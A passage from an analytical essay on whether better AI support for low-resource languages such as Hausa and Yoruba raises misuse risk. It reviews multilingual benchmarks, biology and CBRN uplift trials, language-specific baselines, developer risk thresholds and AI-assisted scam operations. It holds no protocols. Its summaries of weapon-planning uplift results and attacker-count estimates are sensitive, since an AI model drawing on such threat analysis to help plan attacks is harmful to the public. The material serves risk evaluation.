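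The broadest test of these languages is AfroBench. *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, 2026) describes it as covering 64 African languages, 15 kinds of task and 22 datasets. Scores on AfroBench closely follow the amount of digital text in a language. The published scores are out of date, because they describe models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both from early 2025. On a smaller version with 14 African languages, GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages, while Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 79.7 and 66.5. The gap was much wider for Google's open-weight Gemma 3, which averaged 79.5 and 52.6.

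Anthropic's results suggest that gaps of this size have shrunk in Swahili and Yoruba, both of which were in the smaller test. The results are a much weaker guide to Wolof and Lingala, which were also in that test but are not in Anthropic's table. Translation tests by Burkert and colleagues still show a steep drop for languages with little text, so it is not safe to assume that every language has caught up.

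### Why withholding a language would take a deliberate act

Developers mostly no longer need to build support for Swahili or Yoruba separately. Each generation of models has learned more from the same scarce text, and much of the rest of their ability in these languages has come from cross-lingual transfer. A company that tried only to make its next model better at science would probably also make it better at science in Yoruba.

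Models have improved in these languages partly through general progress and partly because developers deliberately collect and translate text. Developers rarely publish details of their training data, so outsiders cannot say how much each has contributed. Shikwambane argues that larger models and more data do not guarantee good results in every language, and reports that small specialised models can beat large general ones on some tasks. The Armenian results are also evidence against a simple rule that larger models are more fluent. But these objections concern how evenly languages improve, and do not imply that a developer could keep improving its models and expect their Yoruba to stay at its 2024 level.

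To withhold support for a language, a developer would now have to remove its text from the training data, train the model not to answer in it, or block it in the finished product. Removing the text is imperfect because web pages mix languages and related languages share vocabulary. Blocking a language requires software that can recognise it. When researchers asked three older general-purpose models to identify languages, the best was right 80% of the time for African languages and almost always right for western European ones. Purpose-built software may do better, but any errors would cut off speakers of languages the developer hadn't meant to block.

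Other companies would not have to follow one company's decision either. Zamir and colleagues built their Chichewa and Māori models from an open-weight model, public web text and commercial translation software, and published both the models and their code. A university group could try to do the same for another language that has a similar amount of text.

The smallest languages stay unsupported unless someone works on them specifically. Inuktitut became usable because a team aligned bilingual news articles and children's books, trained a translation system and connected it to a model. Without such work, speakers are left out even if no developer decides to exclude them. Developers therefore face the choice between supporting and withholding a language most directly with middle-sized languages such as Hausa and Yoruba, which have many speakers and enough text to benefit from general progress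 in models.

### What a multiple-choice score leaves out

In a multiple-choice test, a model has to understand a paragraph and pick one of four answers. Someone who wants technical help needs the model to write pages of clear explanation, keep its terms consistent, and understand hurried follow-up questions. Writing is also harder than reading for a model. Before the extra training, the small Gemma 3 scored 40 when translating from Chichewa into English and 23 from English into Chichewa. Zamir and colleagues also had to train against a tendency to switch languages mid-sentence, a fault that a multiple-choice test would not detect. Users mix languages and write in dialect, so Lelapa, the South African company where Shikwambane works, designs its models to handle both.

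Anthropic's scores also come from models set to reason at maximum length before answering. Someone using a cheaper model or a faster setting may get worse Yoruba than you would expect from the 98.5% score. Haiku 5.5's score of 87.0% could be closer to the quality many people get.

Translated questions are a poor test of whether a model understands the culture of the people who speak a language. *ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026) tests this understanding with proverbs. A model invented short everyday scenes, and other models chose which of four local proverbs fitted each one. In a Japanese example, a maths teacher checks exam papers twice for misprints, and the correct answer is a proverb about tapping a stone bridge before crossing it. Across 14 open-weight models, accuracy in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese was 12 to 52 percentage points lower than on an English proverb test.

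Those numbers probably overstate the cultural gap. Other researchers wrote the English test earlier, while Haj Ahmed and Grissom chose wrong answers that were close to the right one, so their tests may be harder than the English one. The largest model they tested had 35 billion parameters and was far from the strongest available. Japanese also has a huge amount of text, so a gap there cannot come from a shortage of data.

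The risk of misuse also depends on which abilities lag. A model that misunderstands an Amharic proverb will be worse at counselling, teaching literature or writing persuasively in Amharic. It may still explain a chemical reaction correctly, because the reaction is the same everywhere. Textbook science transfers best across languages, and it is closer to hazardous knowledge than cultural knowledge is. A model could therefore become technically useful in a language some time before it becomes a good companion or adviser in it.

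None of these tests measures hazardous knowledge, and no widely used public test appears to measure it language by language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of an earlier model, reports chemical and biological risks in one chapter and multilingual performance in another. The multilingual results come from Global-MMLU and a test of Indian languages, both of which cover general subjects.

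The general tests offer indirect evidence. The English test behind Global-MMLU includes virology, chemistry and computer security at about the level of a university exam, and a model could hardly reach 98.5% of its English score in Yoruba if it did badly in many such subjects. But Anthropic left out the questions that safety filters blocked, which probably include some of those closest to dangerous topics, so the evidence is weakest where it matters most. An exam question also tests one fact or inference at a time, whereas serious misuse would require a long series of correct steps. Even so, it would be surprising if a model that could guide an English reader through difficult laboratory work lost most of that ability in Yoruba. Studies of what novices can do with a model in English are therefore relevant to Yoruba speakers too, although hardly anyone has run such studies in Yoruba.

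## What uplift studies have measured

Most uplift trials compare people who have only web search with people who also have an AI model. In these trials, AI has helped a lot with test questions, has often helped with written plans, and has made much less difference in laboratory work.

### Trials in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. In the summer of 2025, the researchers brought 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to a laboratory near Boston for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology.

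Participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method and choose the right supplies themselves. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) did so.

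With so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have changed which group did better. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Because the tasks proved much harder than they expected, the trial was too small. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

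The separate tasks are more informative because more people completed them. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports that the AI group did better on four of the five. The widest gap was in keeping human cells alive, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 85%. They added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure, but it is still the best available estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped novices in a laboratory. AI probably helped modestly, and it is unlikely to have tripled their chances of success.

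A smaller trial had results more favorable to AI, but it is very weak evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a three-day task to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. Romero-Severson and colleagues report three for the internet-only group, but the successes they describe add up to two. Experts also offered hints to anyone who got stuck, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

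Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) mentions an even smaller laboratory trial in 2024, with eight people. The trial found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI. A trial can miss a real effect when most people can finish the task unaided, because AI has little room to help. It can also miss one when very few people succeed, and in Hong and colleagues' trial hardly anyone finished all the core tasks.

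### Trials with questions and written plans

In 2024, OpenAI tested 100 people and RAND tested 15 teams on written planning. Neither study found that AI gave a statistically significant gain over web search. Trials of later models have found larger effects.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten came from subjects such as philosophy and political science and answered test questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single longer task, with or without AI.

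Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds, which makes the gain sound larger than it was. Reported accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which is three and a half times as high. The improvement was large, but novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong. Many of the questions gave credit only to people who picked every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones.

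Zhang and colleagues also had expert scores for four of the tests, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. However, the results on test questions come from only ten novices, so the estimate could change a lot with a different ten.

Written plans are closer to what a person intending harm would need. Anthropic gave people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Those who had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer errors that would have made the attempt fail. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists the gain as 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4, with only eight to ten people in each group.

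The same paper describes a much larger Amazon trial with 527 participants. Each planned an attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and between four and six experts marked every plan without knowing whether the planner had used AI. Amazon's researchers counted uplift as material only if AI raised a score by at least a tenth of the marking scale and the increase was unlikely to be due to chance, for both new and revised plans. AI met that test only for radiological weapons, and biological weapons caused the least concern. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, repeated the test, and found that the model no longer exceeded the limits.

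Across the four kinds of weapon, experts judged that between 19% and 69% of the AI-assisted plans drew on some instruction from the model that was as good as an expert's. Good instruction therefore did not guarantee a better plan, perhaps because people could find much of the same material by searching. Nobody carried out the plans, so the marks are experts' predictions of what would have worked.

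Newer models have also helped trained people. *RSP Evaluations*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, summarises a trial in which trained biologists wrote virology protocols. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the group without AI to 0.68 for a group that used Mythos Preview as an agent, able to carry out several steps of work on its own. People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.6. No public trial appears to have tested how much AI helps experts with physical laboratory work.

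### Why AI helps more on paper

In a written trial, the model can do the task itself. On one molecular biology test, the novices with AI in Zhang and colleagues' trial scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%, so the novices would have done better by copying its answers. In a laboratory, a model can't hold a pipette or see that a dish of cells looks unhealthy, so its knowledge is useful only as far as the person can act on it.

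Test questions also differ from laboratory work because an expert has already noticed the problem and described it in the right technical terms, which a novice in a laboratory has to do alone. Hong and colleagues found that people with AI ordered their first materials sooner than people without it, but ordered the right materials at about the same rate because the models often recommended the wrong ones.

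Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in that trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second week and the last, AI users became less convinced that it was helping, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Models can also be wrong about the equipment in front of a person. While preparing the Los Alamos trial, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none.

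Laboratory trials are therefore the better guide to what novices can do, but they leave out difficult parts of a real attempt. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and supplies, which a real attacker would have to obtain in secret. They also did not ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project.

### Why the trials may understate current help

The trial by Hong and colleagues tested models that are now well out of date. Developers released four new frontier models while it was running, according to a co-author's reflections published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Participants got access to one of these, GPT-5, about two weeks before the trial ended.

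Models that anyone can download now appear to match or beat the strongest models of mid-2025 on a molecular biology test. The best model in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 49.2% on this test. In November 2026, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gave scores of 48.5% for Reflection's own open-weight model, Beam, and 59.3% for another open-weight model, Kimi K3, though the two teams may have set up the test differently. Reflection warns that such a score does not establish that a model improves anyone's laboratory work, and the contrast between results on paper and in the laboratory supports that warning.

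People are also learning to use the models better. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. METR's author thinks such habits may have led the trial to understate what the models could do, and that other companies may later build tools that make a model more useful than it was in the trial. But participants who used the models most were not clearly more successful, so more practice might not have helped. Without filters, the models also answered more freely than most products do.

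Laboratory evidence will probably always lag behind new models. The trial cost 1.9 million dollars and took four people more than a year, whereas developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR has published a proposal to run large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests developers use in between. Until someone repeats this trial, its estimate of 1.42 is best read as applying to mid-2025. A much larger effect today would be consistent with the research published since.

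### The participants' language

No public uplift trial appears to have compared people who use AI in different languages. Hong and colleagues accepted only people with enough English to follow written technical and safety instructions. They needed that rule for safety, but it excluded everyone who might be newly enabled by better support for another language. The other trials chose people by education and experience. Amazon recruited largely through student and staff mailing lists and, for most weapon types, required at least one university-level course in a relevant science. The Los Alamos participants all worked at an American government laboratory.

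These trials can still give a rough upper limit on what someone could do once AI works well in their language, if a fluent model at best puts a Hausa reader level with an English reader. In mid-2025, about one in twenty English-reading novices completed the core tasks with AI, although all the novices also had the English-language web and a stocked laboratory. The gain from AI might still be larger for people who read only Hausa, but no trial has measured it.

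One result from Zhang and colleagues suggests why the gain could be larger. On a long virology task, the only one of the eight test sets where AI did not help, people scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI had little to add because everyone had received the main scientific paper on the subject, and AI normally helps by finding such material. Model refusals and a mistake in the instructions also affected this task, so the explanation is uncertain. If it is right, AI adds most for people who cannot get or read the source. That would include someone who reads only Hausa and has the English paper but no way to translate it.

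Laboratory skills may depend less on language, since a video of someone handling cells helps even viewers who cannot follow the narration. If demonstrations matter as much as Hong and colleagues' participants believed, a Hausa reader without AI would be at less of a disadvantage in the laboratory than on a written test.

All of these trials are about biology or weapons, so they are no guide to how much a fluent model helps someone commit fraud.

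### Why each language needs its own baseline

The Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund Hong and colleagues' trial, says a baseline should reflect the resources, expertise, time and tools a person would have without the model. It therefore wants a separate baseline for each language.

Consider an invented trial of a harmless task, repairing a solar-powered water pump. Some participants read English, and others read only a low-resource language.

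| Participants | Success with web search | Success with AI as well | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English readers | 20% | 30% | 10 | 1.5 |
| Readers of the other language only | 5% | 28% | 23 | 5.6 |

Uplift is more than twice as large in the second language. For every 1,000 people who get the model, 230 more can repair a pump, compared with 100 more among English readers. But with the model, 28% of readers of the second language can repair a pump, slightly less than the 30% of English readers who can. The ratio of 5.6 is so high mainly because very few readers of the second language could repair a pump without the model.

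If the researchers had no baseline in the second language and used the English one, they would subtract 20 from 28 and get a gain of 8 points. They would then wrongly conclude that the model helps these people less than it helps English readers, when it actually helps them more.

Choosing the right baseline is also harder than running searches in the second language. Many people who read only that language have a phone that can translate English web pages. If 15% of them could repair the pump that way, the model would add only 13 points, and the other 10 would come from a tool they already had. Access to an older AI model that works less well in the language would reduce the new model's contribution further. A trial that gave the comparison group only web pages in their own language would therefore overstate what the new model added.

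A developer who reports only the gain in a misuse study could make support for a language look far more dangerous than it is. If the developer reports only the final level, they could miss a large increase in the number of capable people.

### A safe trial of the effect of language

Researchers could measure the effect of language without involving hazardous knowledge by using a harmless task that resembles skilled technical work, with many steps, some manual skill and a fault to diagnose. The pump task would meet these requirements. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that few people can finish without AI and splitting it into parts so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the next. They also want a result that does not depend on an observer's opinion, such as the amount of water the pump delivers in a minute.

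*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers stop calling such experiments "human uplift studies" and instead name the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. For example, researchers might describe a Hausa study as a trial of how one named model affects the share of pumps repaired by adults who read Hausa but no major language, compared with web search, a translation app and last year's models. They would run a matching trial with English readers.

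Researchers comparing Hausa readers with English readers could randomly assign who gets AI within each group, but not which language a person reads. The groups might also differ in schooling, experience with tools or familiarity with computers, any of which could affect how much AI helps. Recruiting people with similar education would reduce this problem. Researchers could also randomly assign a separate group of bilingual people to use the same model in Hausa or English. This would show how much worse the model's help is in Hausa, although better Hausa support would not newly enable people who can already use the model in English.

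The number of participants is a serious obstacle. If a share p of one group succeeds and a share q of the other, a standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 7.84 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (q − p)²

The 7.84 comes from two common choices, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. For the English readers in the pump example, p is 0.20 and q is 0.30, so each group needs about 290 people. For the other language, p is 0.05 and q is 0.28, so each group needs 37. Showing that the two gains differ would take about 290 people in each of the four groups by the same method, or nearly 1,150 altogether, more than seven times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. An eight-week trial of that size would be very expensive, so the task would have to take a day or two.

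Adding a language to a trial also costs more than adding a model. METR's author says most of a trial's costs are fixed and adding another AI model is straightforward once participants are in place. Another language needs new participants, new instructions and staff who speak it. Even so, a trial about pumps would not need native speakers who are also weapons experts.

A trial with harmless tasks could not show whether safeguards work, because nobody would ask for anything dangerous. It might also miss gaps in a model's scientific vocabulary. But if Hausa readers with AI did nearly as well as English readers on several technical tasks, the English laboratory results would be a reasonable guide to Hausa readers too. If Hausa readers did much worse, high scores on translated multiple-choice tests would overstate how useful the model is to them.

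Uplift studies would benefit from including some people with technical training, because *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university-level training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices.

### Who developers' risk thresholds are about

Large developers publish thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards, and most describe the person the model might help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* compares them. OpenAI refers to "novice actors", and Google DeepMind describes people by their resources. Amazon refers to people who are not experts, and Amazon's researchers interpret this as people with a little scientific training.

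Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its best model would help people with a basic scientific education. In its September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic went further and judged that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities but, with some uncertainty, falls below CB-2. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of that report, the experts who assessed the model all agreed that it was not equal to a world-leading specialist. Anthropic had already concluded in its June report on the earlier Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced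 threat actors".

None of these definitions mentions language. Someone with a basic technical background who reads only Yoruba fits Anthropic's description as well as an English reader does, so the threshold already covers them. The testing leaves a gap, though, because a developer who compares English readers using the model with English readers using only the English-language web learns little about whether the model makes a bigger difference to people who don't read English.

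Amazon's criteria for choosing participants may not account for language. Its researchers excluded people with no training because they thought such people could not act on technical advice, and people with a lot of training because they thought such people could manage without it. The second exclusion assumes that trained people can already find the information they need. That is reasonable for a chemist who reads English, but less so for one who has studied and worked only in a language with few technical publications.

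Comparing a model with its rivals can hide the same thing. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as limited, meaning it does not materially add to the threat already posed by comparable open-weight models. A comparison based on English test scores will miss the risk added by a model that scores no higher in biology than its rivals but is the first to explain the subject well in Hausa.

Meta's framework comes closest to raising the issue, because its baseline consists of textbooks, the internet and existing AI. All three are much poorer in Hausa than in English, so a developer would have to measure the baseline separately for Hausa readers. The first model to become fluent in Hausa would show a large gain over existing AI, but a later model that was just as capable of helping someone do harm might show almost none, because the baseline would already include the first.

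## Who is held back by language today

Even if a fluent model gives Hausa readers more uplift than English readers, it makes a serious attack more likely only if some Hausa readers want to cause grave harm, have the training and resources to attempt it, and can't already get the help they need in a major language or through a translation tool. Nobody has counted such people. Research on schools, universities and scientific work suggests they are rare, because the institutions that teach difficult technical work usually also require a major language. Fraud takes far less schooling, so language holds back many more of the people who might commit it.

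### Counting potential attackers

The four-factor estimate described earlier hides training and language inside its other numbers. A version that separates them is

expected extra attacks = N × i × t × b × d

N is the number of people whom a model newly serves in their own language, and i is the share of them who intend grave harm. Of those who intend it, t is the share who also have the training and means. Of that smaller group, b is the share whom language blocks even with translation apps and bilingual friends, and d is how much the model raises their chance of success. The calculation below uses invented numbers and stops before d.

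| Step | If language blocks 10% | If language blocks 60% |
|---|---|---|
| People newly served | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| With harmful intent (one in a million) | 100 | 100 |
| Also with training and means (1%) | 1 | 1 |
| Also blocked by language | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A tenth of a person is an average, so across ten languages with the numbers in the middle column, we would expect one speaker who had the intent, training and means and was held back only by language. If the model then raised that person's chance of success by one percentage point, each language would add 0.001 attacks on average, or 0.006 with the higher figure. Everyone counted at this stage has training, so trials with novices are a poor guide to how much the model would raise their chance of success.

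The estimated share of people with harmful intent could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and no survey is likely to settle it. Research on education can do more to reduce the uncertainty about the share of people held back by language.

### The language of scientific training

In much of Africa, people study science in English, French or another colonial language. South African schools may teach in a child's home language until grade 3, but from grade 4 they teach every subject except the home language in English or Afrikaans, according to *Challenges in the application of the Tshivenda scientific register*. Johannsen Obanda of AfricArXiv, a public archive of African research papers, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Finding the words* that "most researchers learn or get their instruction in colonial languages".

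Medicine is the best-documented field, and its students also learn chemistry and microbiology. *Decolonizing medical education*, a 2025 systematic review, reports that 74 countries, mostly in developing regions, teach medicine in a foreign language. Another 105 teach it in their own language, but these presumably include countries whose language is a major one, such as Britain and Mexico. *Still teaching 1948*, a paper on Nigerian medical schools, compares Nigeria's inherited language of instruction with English in Egypt and French in Tunisia. Morocco also teaches medicine in French, but *Preimplementation Needs Assessment for English-Medium Instruction Among Medical Students* describes an emerging shift there to English, another major language.

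*The Returns to English-Language Skills in India* (Azam, Chin and Prakash, 2010) uses a national survey from 2005. Almost 89% of adults with at least a bachelor's degree could speak some English, compared with 56% of those with 10 to 14 years of schooling and 11% of those with five to nine. Almost nobody with less schooling could. Students in many subjects could take their courses and exams in Hindi or a state language, but science and engineering were exceptions, so the share of science graduates who knew English was probably higher than 89%.

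Trained people also have a reason to keep up their English after university. Azam and colleagues found that men who spoke fluent English earned 34% more per hour than men who spoke none, and that the difference was larger among more educated workers. English is also more common where the resources for a serious attack are. In cities, where most laboratories and suppliers are, 35% of adults spoke some English, compared with 14% in the countryside.

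The 89% figure may overstate how many graduates can use technical material in English. The survey asked about speaking rather than reading, and most of the people who spoke English spoke only a little. Only 4% of all adults could converse fluently. A graduate who can manage a short conversation may not be able to follow a laboratory protocol, so language could block many more than the 11% of graduates who spoke no English. Even people who study in English can struggle with it. *Still teaching 1948* cites research in Egypt in which both medical students and staff reported persistent trouble understanding and communicating in English.

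Some languages also lack the vocabulary for advanced training. Language Log's *Creating scientific terminology for African languages* quotes a 2021 Nature article reporting that isiZulu, which more than 14 million people speak, has a word for germs, *amagciwane*, but no separate words for viruses and bacteria. It would be hard to train as a microbiologist entirely in a language that does not distinguish the two. AfricArXiv and Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, set out that year to translate 180 scientific papers into six African languages and expected to have to invent words.

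Syria is an exception to the general pattern. A medical college for Arabs opened in Damascus in 1919, and *Language of Medical Instruction in Palestine* says that Syria may be the only Arabic-speaking country to have taught medicine systematically in Arabic for more than a century. A Syrian doctor could therefore be fully trained while reading little English or French. But this teaching has required Arabic textbooks, so the doctor would not lack technical reading.

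Language can hold back many trained people only where a country teaches science in its own language but that language has little technical literature. This is probably uncommon, because teaching science in a language tends to produce such a literature. It is most likely in countries with middle-sized national languages, where universities teach the basics in the national language but rely on foreign journals for advanced material. The Pashto-trained technician imagined earlier would be in this position.

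Known attackers such as Aum Shinrikyo's scientists fit the general pattern. But these cases are weak evidence about language barriers, because people who give up for lack of instructions they can read rarely come to anyone's attention.

### Why averages mislead

The calculation needs the share of people who speak no English among those who already have training. In the Indian survey, about 80% of all adults spoke no English, but only 11% of graduates spoke none. If one trained person with harmful intent remains before the language step, the graduate figure gives 0.11 people held back by language, while the national average gives 0.8. The national average overstates the number about sevenfold because most people who speak no English also lack the training.

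Adding languages together can hide the opposite problem, where one language accounts for most of the total. For example, two hypothetical countries might each have 50 million people and the same share of people with intent and training as before. One teaches science in English, and language blocks 5% of its trained people. The other teaches science in a local language with few technical books, and language blocks 70%. The first country adds 0.025 people to the total and the second adds 0.35, or 93% of the sum. A developer worried about newly enabled attackers would learn more by identifying languages like the second country's than by counting the languages its model has gained.

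The calculation also treats people as if they acted alone, but a group needs only one member who can read the material. If each trained person has a 60% chance of being blocked by language, the chance that all three trained members of a group are blocked is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. With five members it is about 8%. The real chances are probably higher, because members who went to the same schools tend to know the same languages. Even so, language should hold back an organised group less than a lone individual. A lone individual also risks exposure by asking a human translator for help with a weapon. A fluent model removes the need for a translator, although the company that runs it may be monitoring the account.

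### The cost of working in a second language

Many people who can use English still find it slow. *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda et al., 2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities. Among those who had published only one paper in English, scientists from countries with low English proficiency (Bangladesh, Japan and Nepal) took a median of 90.8% longer than native speakers to read an English paper. For scientists from countries with moderate proficiency (Bolivia, Spain and Ukraine), the median was 46.6%. Both groups would have needed less time than native English speakers to read the same paper in their first language, so the delay came from reading in English, not from slow reading in general.

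For a doctoral student, the extra reading time adds up to as many as 19 working days a year. A model that explained papers well in Nepali could save much of that time, for honest researchers and for anyone else. But if a paper takes a native speaker an hour, 90.8% longer is still less than two hours, which would slow a determined person down without stopping them. The survey cannot show how many people English stops altogether, because Amano and colleagues included only scientists who had already published a paper in English.

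In trade, fairly modest language barriers do keep people away. In *Does machine translation affect international trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu found that a new machine translation system on eBay raised exports there by 10.9%, an effect MIT News compares to making the world 26% smaller. But a shopper who can't understand a listing will buy something else, while someone who has spent months planning an attack has more reason to persist. Bad translation therefore probably deters a smaller share of attackers than of shoppers.

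The best evidence that language can hold capable people back comes from the nineteenth century. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84% of technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic, and very few were in Japanese. Translators could do little to add more because Japanese, like isiZulu today, lacked words for much of the new technology. The Japanese government then produced a technical dictionary and paid for translation on a huge scale. By 1890, only English and French had more technical books than Japanese. Between 1883 and 1896, the share of manufactured goods in Japan's exports tripled.

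Other reforms were under way in Japan, so the timing alone does not prove that the books mattered. To test this, Juhász and colleagues measured how closely each industry's manuals resembled the text of British patents, to estimate how much the industry stood to learn from them. Japanese industries with more to learn grew faster after the translations appeared, but not before. Poorer countries without a technical literature of their own showed no such pattern. Juhász and colleagues conclude that easy access to technical knowledge, which then usually meant access in one's own language, was necessary for modern manufacturing to spread, though not sufficient.

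Japanese entrepreneurs in 1880 were in the position the calculation describes. They had money, workers and a purpose, but could not read how the machines worked. Their case is a serious objection to the view that language never matters to capable people. It differs from misuse today, though, because few people in Japan could then read a European language and nobody had translation software. An economy also gains from thousands of small improvements that many people make over many years, while an attack depends on whether one particular person is stuck.

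The Japanese case may be more relevant in the long run. Today most scientists learn a major language because they have no other way to study. If AI lets people learn advanced chemistry in Hausa, more people will have training, and fewer of them will have needed English to get it. That would greatly benefit Hausa speakers, but it could also increase the number of people in the last row of the table, even if people were no more likely to intend harm.

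Better translation reduces the number of trained people held back by language. Earlier models will already have helped some of them past the barrier, so the language support in each new release should be decisive for fewer people.

### When a tiny number matters

If such people occur independently of one another, an expected number of 0.1 means the chance that at least one exists is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. For an expected number of 0.6, the chance is about 45%.

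How much this matters depends on how many people an attack would kill. If the model raises the chance of success by one percentage point, as assumed earlier, the expected number of extra attacks is 0.001 or 0.006. If an attack would kill ten people, the expected toll is 0.01 or 0.06 deaths, which is tiny next to almost any benefit of serving 100 million people. If it would kill a million, the expected toll is 1,000 or 6,000 deaths. Someone who believes that AI could help a single trained person cause a pandemic can therefore accept that better language support newly enables hardly anyone and still worry about it.

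The same reasoning applies more strongly to English. Among 100 million English readers with the same rates of intent and training, there is one trained person with harmful intent, and language does not block that person. A general upgrade that raised this person's chance of success by one percentage point would add 0.01 attacks, about 1.7 to 10 times what the language support added. Someone blocked by language may well gain more from a model than someone who already had good sources, which would narrow or reverse the difference. If not, the numbers support the earlier objection that it would be unfair to hold back Hausa support alone.

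### Crimes that take less training

More people are willing to defraud strangers than to kill them, and fraud takes little training. Language also holds back more of these people, because they don't need to be well educated, and people with less schooling are less likely to speak English. In the Indian survey, 89% of adults with five to nine years of schooling spoke no English.

Suppose one person in 10,000 would defraud foreigners online, and half of those people have what they need, mostly a phone and some time. In a population of 100 million, that is 5,000 people. If language blocks 60% of them, a fluent model could newly enable 3,000, compared with 0.6 in the skilled-attack example. Each fraudster would do far less harm than a skilled attacker.

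Fluent AI creates new offenders mainly in the case Chaudhry described in TIME, where someone wants to cheat English speakers but knows no English. A gang that begins writing to Hausa speakers gains new targets, but its members were already offenders. A Hausa speaker who cheats other Hausa speakers never faced a language barrier, although AI might help them write more or better messages.

Recent reports on misuse mostly describe existing gangs reaching new targets. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes a network that offered people high pay for trivial online tasks and then asked them for money. Its operators spoke Chinese and probably worked in Cambodia. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate between Chinese and other languages, including English, Spanish, Swahili, Haitian Creole and Kinyarwanda. A few years earlier, the gang would have struggled to hold a conversation in Kinyarwanda.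 Translation gave it new targets among Kinyarwanda speakers without turning those speakers into fraudsters.

Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whose native language is Malayalam, told reporters for an investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary series FRONTLINE that traffickers had taken him to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he posed as a young Singaporean woman (ABC News, *Four days to make victims fall in love*, 2026). Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a month, including a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a dairy farmer in Georgia. He worked across dozens of languages using software built on American AI models, chiefly ChatGPT and Gemini.

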